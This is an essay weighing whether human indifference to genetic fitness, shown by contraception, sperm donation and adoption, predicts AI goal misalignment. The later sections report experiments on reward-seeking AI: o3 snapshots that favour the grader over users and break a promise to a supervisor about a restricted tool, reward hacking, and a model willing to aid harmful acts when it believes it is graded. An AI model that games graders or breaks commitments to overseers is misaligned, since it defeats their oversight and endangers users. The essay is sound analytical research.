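Nobody has carried out a treatment that leaves a child without DNA, so the claim that parents would welcome one is a prediction, though a plausible one. A mother whose son was dying of an inherited disease would hardly refuse a cure because it would leave him without DNA. Some people, however, say they would object. PashaKamyshev wrote that he obviously cares whether his children have genomes, and that he dislikes genetic engineering altogether. Tekofsky would accept a move to silicon if it preserved the continuity of her family line, which depends on the information in the genome.

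Her answer shows that the description doesn't specify which of two ways the treatment would work. The new machinery might carry the same information as the old DNA and pass it on, so that the grandchildren would still have their grandmother's nose. Or everyone might receive identical machinery, so that the grandchildren would resemble her no more than they resembled anyone else. Parents might welcome the first but hesitate over the second. Couples who choose difficult fertility treatment over donor sperm show that many people care about a genetic tie, even if they often settle for a child without one.

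### Molecules or traits

The first kind of treatment might not reduce the parents' fitness at all. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in the discussion of *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that past selection doesn't determine whether "fitness" means copies of DNA or copies of the pattern that DNA carries. Until now, every parent who passed on one also passed on the other. If a woman's three children all replaced their DNA with machinery carrying the same information, her fitness would fall from three to zero when counted by DNA but stay at three when counted by pattern.

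*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 blog post, argues that selection favours whatever spreads a heritable trait, and that the DNA molecule matters only because it carries the trait. If selection favoured copies of the molecule itself, animals should fill their cells with spare copies of the genome, which would take almost no resources. They don't, and human red blood cells even get rid of their nuclei.

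Yudkowsky and Soares granted that people may care about "passing on some of our traits" but doubted that they care about genes specifically. The post replies that passing on traits is exactly what propagating one's genes means. A commenter noted that the post itself describes a case where the two differ, since an organism can make more DNA without making more offspring, but still thought the distinction between traits and molecules was a good one.

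The post is right about selection, and its point fits the narrow definition of a gene as a heritable difference. That point undermines the inference from DNA-free children if the new machinery preserves the family's heritable differences. But the post also claims that most people want their genes to spread, because they want a future with many people like themselves in body and behaviour. This confuses the traits humans share with those that differ between them. If a woman hopes there will always be people with two legs and a sense of humour, her neighbours' children can satisfy that hope, but her own fitness depends on the variants that distinguish her from her neighbours.

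Wanting to pass on a few favourite traits isn't the same as wanting fitness either. Tekofsky wrote that she identifies with a "bloodline" but that her mediocre eyesight isn't part of it. A gene variant for weak eyes counts towards inclusive fitness just as one for musical talent does.

Some commenters wanted to count culture as well as genes. One, averros, thought that any talk of human fitness was meaningless if it left out the spread of ideas and customs. Another argued that a man who donates to a sperm bank can't pass on his ideas to the resulting children. TekhneMakre replied that the donor has still increased his genetic fitness, and that he can still bring up other children in his own way. Counting culture does make adoption look more like fitness-seeking, since an adopted child can inherit a language, a religion or a family firm. But it also moves the discussion away from genetic fitness,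 since a childless teacher with many devoted pupils might then count as very fit.

Soares had anticipated some of this. He agreed that natural selection can't want anything, so there is no fact about whether it "wanted" DNA or descendants, but he denied that this helps. Even if selection could tell us that it had meant genes all along, he said, we would not particularly care. Turner asked why, in that case, Soares had brought up genomes.

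Turner's complaint is fair, but it affects only the thought experiment about DNA. A child conceived with donated sperm inherits both the donor's DNA and his heritable traits, while an unrelated adopted child inherits neither from its adoptive parents. A man who doesn't donate sperm is therefore passing up fitness whether fitness is measured by DNA or by heritable traits, and so is a couple who stop at two children when they could have raised four.

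### A parent's sense of lineage

Tekofsky's testimony that pregnancy made her feel part of a lineage is the best evidence that an ordinary parent can care about something like a genetic line. She found the change disorienting, and it pointed so strongly towards fitness that she thought it was obviously wrong to deny that people pursue fitness. She had assumed that people who disagreed didn't know that anyone felt this way.

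She is related to a first cousin by 1/8 and to a child by 1/2, so four cousins together count as much as one child. If a woman with eight first cousins wanted fitness as such, they would already have given her twice as much reason to feel part of a lineage as her first baby would, at least if they needed her help as much. The care that pregnancy triggered therefore looks like a drive rather than a wish for fitness.

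PashaKamyshev reports a similar change but explains it differently. Eight years earlier he had agreed with Soares, but after marrying and having a child he disagreed with almost every point. He suspects that people looking for a partner hide their motives from themselves, because admitting that they enjoy art partly to impress others seems low-status. In his view, once they have a child they no longer need the deception and can see what they wanted all along.

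Both explanations predict that parenthood will change how people see themselves, but their predictions differ for parents whose children are not genetically theirs. If having a child reveals an existing wish for genetic descendants, a woman who gives birth from a donated egg should feel little of what Tekofsky felt, since the baby doesn't continue her genetic line. If pregnancy and caring for a baby trigger a drive instead, she should feel much the same as Tekofsky did. Nobody seems to have asked such women specifically about lineage, though the evidence from donated embryos and adoption suggests that parents' devotion depends little on a genetic tie.

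## What the examples can and cannot say about AI training

Very few people, then, want genetic descendants as such, although their drives spread only because those drives led to descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a warning about AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection kept or discarded gene variants by one measure, their effect on inclusive fitness.
2. The people it produced want other things, such as sex, status and children, which used to raise fitness.
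3. New technology gave people ways to get these things without raising their fitness. They used it, even after they had learned what fitness was.
4. Training likewise keeps or discards variants of an AI system by a score, and nobody writes the goal into the system directly.
5. A trained system may therefore pursue something other than its training objective, and this may show only when it has options that it lacked in training.

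Contraception is usually cited as evidence that technology lets people satisfy their drives without increasing their genetic fitness. The shortage of sperm donors is better evidence than contraception that fitness was never people's goal. Adoption adds little evidence because so few fertile couples adopt unrelated children.

Yudkowsky generalised the point in his essay *AGI Ruin*. Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, quotes it in a critical reply, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Yudkowsky says that training an AI very hard on an exact measure of error doesn't make the AI represent that measure internally and pursue it when conditions change. He also observes that people's behaviour did not diverge from fitness as soon as they took up farming. Contraception and much other technology came far later and, by evolutionary standards, all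 at once, so many of the conditions that had tied behaviour to fitness stopped holding at about the same time. If AI is similar, a long period of good behaviour gives little reassurance that it will continue.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

One case is enough to establish the weak conclusion, that a mind shaped by an objective can fail to adopt that objective as its goal. The strong conclusion is that we should expect this to happen with AI, and that the results will be disastrous. A single case doesn't show how often something happens, so the strong conclusion needs further premises about how closely training resembles evolution and how much harm a mismatch would do.

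Sotala draws much the same distinction. He accepts that a drive keeps producing the same behaviour even when that behaviour no longer has the consequences that made the drive spread. But he rejects a claim he finds implied in many versions of the argument, that an AI's behaviour will by default depart from the intended goal until it is practically unrecognisable. The commenter he was debating replied that the first, weaker claim was already enough to worry about.

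Soares argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that two goals which look alike in ordinary conditions can recommend very different things at the extremes, and that a powerful optimiser goes to extremes. Alex Turner thought this argument was too broad. He imagined a copy of himself that also valued coffee, at $40 a month, and asked whether the two of them would become enemies as soon as one gained great power. They presumably wouldn't, since anyone with great power could easily spare the coffee. A system that wanted as much of something as possible would not be so easily satisfied. How bad a mismatch is therefore depends on what the other goal is and whether it can be satisfied, and we can't learn either of these things about an AI from people's use of condoms.

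### What evolution could change

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the human case is no evidence about AI. In the discussion of Soares's post, he pointed out that evolution could change only how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. People form their values during their lifetimes, and natural selection can't correct those values in an adult.

Pope quantifies the difference in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). If a brain makes two small changes to itself every second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. In that time, selection takes one step, which slightly changes how common some gene variants are. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, has no such division between selection and learning. At each step it calculates how a small change in each of the network's internal numbers would affect the score, then adjusts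 them all slightly to improve it. Whatever values the network has are stored in those numbers, so training acts on the values directly.

Pope also agrees with Yudkowsky that our ancestors had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so rewards in the brain could only have taught them to value things they could think about or perceive. Pope compares the chance that their descendants would value fitness anyway to the chance of landing a plane at a particular airport when you don't know where the airport is and all you can do is alter the shape of the fuselage before take-off.

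This weakens the sperm and egg donation examples most, because they depend on people failing to pursue fitness once they understand it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we think it equally likely that trained AI systems usually end up with goals other than their training objective and that they rarely do. Suppose also that people's indifference to sperm banks was 99 per cent likely if such goals are usual in AI, but only 10 per cent likely if they are rare. Seeing that indifference should then raise our confidence that such goals are usual from 50 to 91 per cent. If Pope is right, however, people would almost certainly have been indifferent to sperm banks whether such goals are usual or rare in AI. If we replace the 10 per cent with 95, our confidence rises only to 51 per cent.

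James Payor replied that gradient descent, just like evolution, improves results regardless of how they are produced. It makes whatever small changes improve the score, rather than finding and editing a part of the network that contains the values, and these changes may add up to a mess that further training never cleans up. As possible evidence, he mentioned that language models are hard to retrain to fill in text missing from the middle of a passage, although they learn to do so easily if their training includes the task from the beginning.

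Pope answered that the difference he had in mind was evolution's reliance on a second learning process, the one in the brain, rather than its blindness. He and Payor were therefore arguing about separate things, and both seem to me largely right. Payor gives a reason to think that training could produce the wrong goals without anyone intending it, which is all the weak conclusion requires. But his argument does not make the sperm banks evidence of how often this will happen.

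Contraception is a flawed example for a different reason. In Yudkowsky's story, a mind forms in one environment and then enters another, but nobody alive today grew up in the Pleistocene. A man born in 1990 learned what he likes in a world where condoms were widely available. Pope would count him and a forager as two separate training runs of a similar brain, and two runs on different data can easily give different results. People who were already adults when the pill became available fit Yudkowsky's story better, though they too were still learning.

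Pope concludes that we should stop citing evolution altogether once we know why it produced minds indifferent to fitness and that AI developers work differently. He compares evolution to a car maker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can learn nothing from its accident statistics. His argument is sound if the two-level process fully explains the indifference to fitness, but the blindness Payor describes may be a second cause, and AI training shares that blindness.

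Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not pursue it directly. Pope expects AI systems to acquire a concept of human values during training, which would let training teach them to pursue those values. But a language model has also read a great deal about graders, rewards and how developers train models. It can therefore represent its own training objective, and might come to pursue that objective directly.

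### Whether fitness was ever the target

Sotala's main objection is to the first step of the argument. He imagines breeding moths for a light colour. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 have one light copy and one "dark" copy, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder picks the moths that look light enough to him: all 36 of the lightest group, 36 of the mixed group and 8 of the darkest. If each chosen moth contributes a hundred sperm or eggs, the light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark one from 80 to 2,600. Dividing each variant's new count by its old one gives a fitness of 45 for light and 32.5 for dark. But the breeder was selecting for light moths, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly he favoured them.

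In nature, the favoured trait keeps changing. Most peppered moths in England were pale until soot blackened the cities and made dark moths harder for birds to see. When the air cleared, pale moths became the most common again. Some bacteria make a poison together with its antidote, which gives them an advantage until all their surviving neighbours are immune. Bacteria that save energy by making no poison then spread, followed by bacteria that make no antidote either, and these can be poisoned, so making the poison becomes an advantage again.

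Sotala thinks we should ask whether people still want the particular things that selection favoured, and he finds that they mostly do. They want sex and children, and they take care of the children they have. Someone who trains an AI on one target throughout should, if anything, get a more reliable result than evolution did.

He attacks the example of contraception. Foragers could always limit their families by infanticide or neglect. The Ache of Paraguay disposed of about a fifth of their children, and during one period of fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom small children were a burden, had smaller families than farmers, who could put children to work. On this account, people have always weighed children against other things, and modern contraception has only made it easier to act on what they decide.

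Sotala's objection rightly corrects the idea that people had sex without limiting births until condoms were available, but the mismatch remains. A forager who gave up a newborn may have saved its older brother, whereas the Swedish family records show no comparable gain from small families today. People may still make these decisions the way their ancestors did, even though doing so no longer serves their fitness. The objection has little bearing on sperm banks, since Sotala agrees that people never had fitness as their explicit goal.

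The commenter who debated him conceded that "fitness is the objective" is sloppy shorthand, but said the imprecision matters little. Birds and soot determined which colour helped moths survive and breed, so survival and breeding describe the target better than any colour does. Targets also shift in AI training. A program learning to play Go against copies of itself may win early on with a tactic that later copies can defeat, and training then stops rewarding that tactic.

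His more important reply was about abstract drives, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death. Unlike the blink reflex, which is hardly distinct from the behaviour it produces, these drives don't specify what a person should do. For most of history they could not lead anybody to try to eradicate a disease, because nobody knew how diseases worked. Once people knew, the same drives led them to build microscopes, set up international health bodies and eradicate smallpox. An outside observer might have thought that a new drive had appeared. A system can therefore keep exactly the drives it acquired in training and still do things that nobody saw it do during training.

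Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood the campaign against smallpox, and might have cheered. He suggested that if an AI's drives carried over to new situations in the same way, we would generally be happy with the outcome. But if our ancestors had cheered, it would have been because they hated disease as much as we do. The comparison is reassuring only if the AI has the drives we hoped for. For example, if an AI has been helpful because of a drive for approval, new options may lead it to get approval in ways that don't help anyone.

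### Humanity's numbers

Jacob Cannell, another critic of the analogy, thinks that evolution succeeded. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) measures success by the number of copies of human genes, on which humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. He accuses Soares of objecting to a detail of the design while ignoring how well it has performed. Cannell was expecting a child when he wrote this, and described it as "planned for reasons I cannot fully yet articulate".

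Cannell's objection applies to all three examples, since the human population has kept growing despite contraception, unfilled donor places at sperm banks and the adoption of strangers. He adds that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we should find the ruins of intelligent species that had died out. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence, because there would also be none if no earlier species had become intelligent enough to build anything.

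One commenter replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which need not make a species numerous. Suppose that couples with a certain gene always have a tenth more children than couples without it, but that everyone has fewer children as the gene spreads. The first carriers have 2.2 children per couple, but by the time everybody carries the gene, couples have 1.8 and the population is shrinking. We can also infer little about motives from population size, for the reasons Symons gave, and better food and medicine explain much of the growth.

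In the discussion of *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue about his essay, Cannell maintained that the correct measure is the success of the species' whole set of genes. He also argued that the choice of measure hardly matters, since humans do well on any reasonable one. The feared outcome for AI is human extinction, which would score zero, and nothing like that has happened to our genes.

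A better reply is that the score could still change. People have had reliable contraception for only two or three generations, and average births per woman are already close to the level at which a population stops growing. As another commenter observed, people with the most freedom to choose their family size tend to choose smaller families. Each new technology gives people more ways to satisfy their drives without passing on genes. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces a person's DNA. If everyone took it, no copies of human DNA would remain, even though people and their children flourished. Selection might favour people who resisted, but it works slowly.

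Cannell's figures still count against the strong conclusion. Minds that don't care about fitness have so far produced an enormous amount of it, so minds with other goals need not be disastrous for whatever selected them. But an AI that served its developers well only until it had better options would give them little reassurance.

### Evidence from AI systems

Pope advised basing predictions about AI on evidence from AI, and there is now a good deal of it. Much of it concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely.

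Experiments with AI now support the weak conclusion without the human examples. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. This is a cleaner example of a proxy goal than any of the human ones, because the researchers knew exactly what they had rewarded and could move the coin to test what the agent had learned.

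Large language models are harder to test. A model that follows the developers' wishes will behave the same as one that follows the grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between the two by changing what models believed about the grader. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

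They began with harmless matters of programming style, such as which of two equivalent ways to use when building a list. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B. A second copy read the reverse. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

gap = (share of A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (share of A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

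If one copy uses style A in 70 per cent of its answers and the other in 30 per cent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that sides with users has a negative gap. The researchers needed the grader and users to disagree because a model that learns only that the grader likes style A might infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's model o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. The snapshots often favored the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership, and on average did so more as training went on. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and the leadership, the gap stayed small and changed comparatively little.

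They also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish the job without it. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the results:

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
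|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early snapshot and by nearly 70 in the late one.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party each time. They also tried it on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack (exploit flaws in the grading to score well). Its gap on one feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second, weaker reward-hacking model.

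The results cover a few programming tasks and unfinished versions of one model, so we can't infer from them how strongly released models seek reward. Newer models show signs of something similar. The paper reports that Anthropic found internal signs of attention to a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. But a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it.

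### When the score becomes the goal

Reward-seeking differs from the human case. One test of a fitness maximiser was whether a man who seduces strangers would switch to donating at a sperm clinic on learning that it produces more children. Most men who hear about sperm banks carry on as before. Højmark and colleagues gave models a similar test by changing which behaviour the models believed would score well. The late snapshot of o3 largely changed its behaviour to match, because it had come to follow something close to the score itself rather than a fixed proxy for it.

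A model that optimizes only for a high score isn't inner misaligned in the strict sense, because it pursues the objective it was trained on. It can still act against its developers' wishes, because the score measures those wishes imperfectly. Evolution offers no parallel to that failure, since natural selection had no intentions for fitness to measure badly. The examples of contraception and gamete donation can therefore illustrate how a model might learn a goal other than its training objective, but not how the objective itself might fail to capture what developers want.

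The contrast may be less sharp than it looks. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or might seek it to protect some other goal, for instance from being changed by further training. Their test doesn't distinguish the two. A model with a hidden goal would be closer to the human case, except that people never had to pursue fitness to protect their other goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward is only one of several closely related things a model might care about. Such "fitness-seekers" would be closer to explicit fitness maximisers than almost any human is.

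Why would models come to seek reward when people never came to seek fitness? Recent work on how traits spread in training suggests part of an answer. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adapts the Price equation, which biologists use to track selection. In its simplest form it reads

change in a trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average w

where z is the trait, w is how much selection multiplies whatever carries it, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two go together. Suppose that half of a model's answers open with a compliment, and that a round of training multiplies those answers by 1.2 and the rest by 0.8. The covariance is 0.1 and the average of w is 1, so the share with compliments rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The grader need not care about compliments. It is enough that they tend to accompany good answers, much as sweetness once accompanied calories.

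The paper first tests this on a very simple model, a table of possible actions and their probabilities. Each action has a hidden quality that determines its reward and a trait that doesn't affect the reward. Traits that tended to accompany high quality became more common and those that accompanied low quality became rarer, closely following the equation. So training and natural selection share some mathematics. This mathematics describes what spreads during selection, but it isn't enough by itself to predict what a system will do with options it has never had.

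Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from several AI organisations, introduces a related framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that variety in training is one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, enough variety in the training tasks makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

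Suppose, for example, that training consists of 10,000 attempts spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind can earn reward in at most 100 attempts, while working out what the grader rewards may help in all 10,000. If the same attempts were spread over 1,000 kinds of task, the narrow habit could earn reward in at most ten.

Ancestral environments varied, as training environments do, but a strategy can spread only if some individuals already use it occasionally. Nobody in the Pleistocene was working out how to raise inclusive fitness, because nobody had the concept, and anyone who had tried would have waited two generations for the result. Those two conditions kept people attached to their proxies. Neither holds for a language model in training, which can often infer from the files it is given what the grader will reward, and which receives a score soon after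 each attempt.

### How far a trained habit spreads

The strong conclusion also assumes that what a system learns in training will carry over badly to new situations. Experiments on AI models give mixed results. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 study in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. After that training, the model gave immoral answers on unrelated subjects, such as theft as a way to make money and Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

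In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic got a different result. They trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst tasks they could find, including ones that rewarded cheating. It cheated readily on graded tasks, but it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It would do such things, however, if it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. Astral Codex Ten interprets this to mean that the bad behaviour spread from graded tasks to other graded tasks but did not change the model's ethics elsewhere.

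Good behaviour can also spread beyond the situations used in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added to a model's usual training a small share of realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone improved results outside health. The model also better resisted prompts and further training designed to make it behave badly.

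These results make it hard to maintain either that trained goals go badly astray by default or that they reliably carry over. The outcome seems to depend on what the developers reward and how the model interprets it. We could not have learned this from the human case, which is a single run of a very different process. The experiments are also limited, because researchers can count only the failures they detect. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) found in four controlled environments that language models learned to exploit loopholes in their rewards, and that the usual monitoring of performance could easily miss this.
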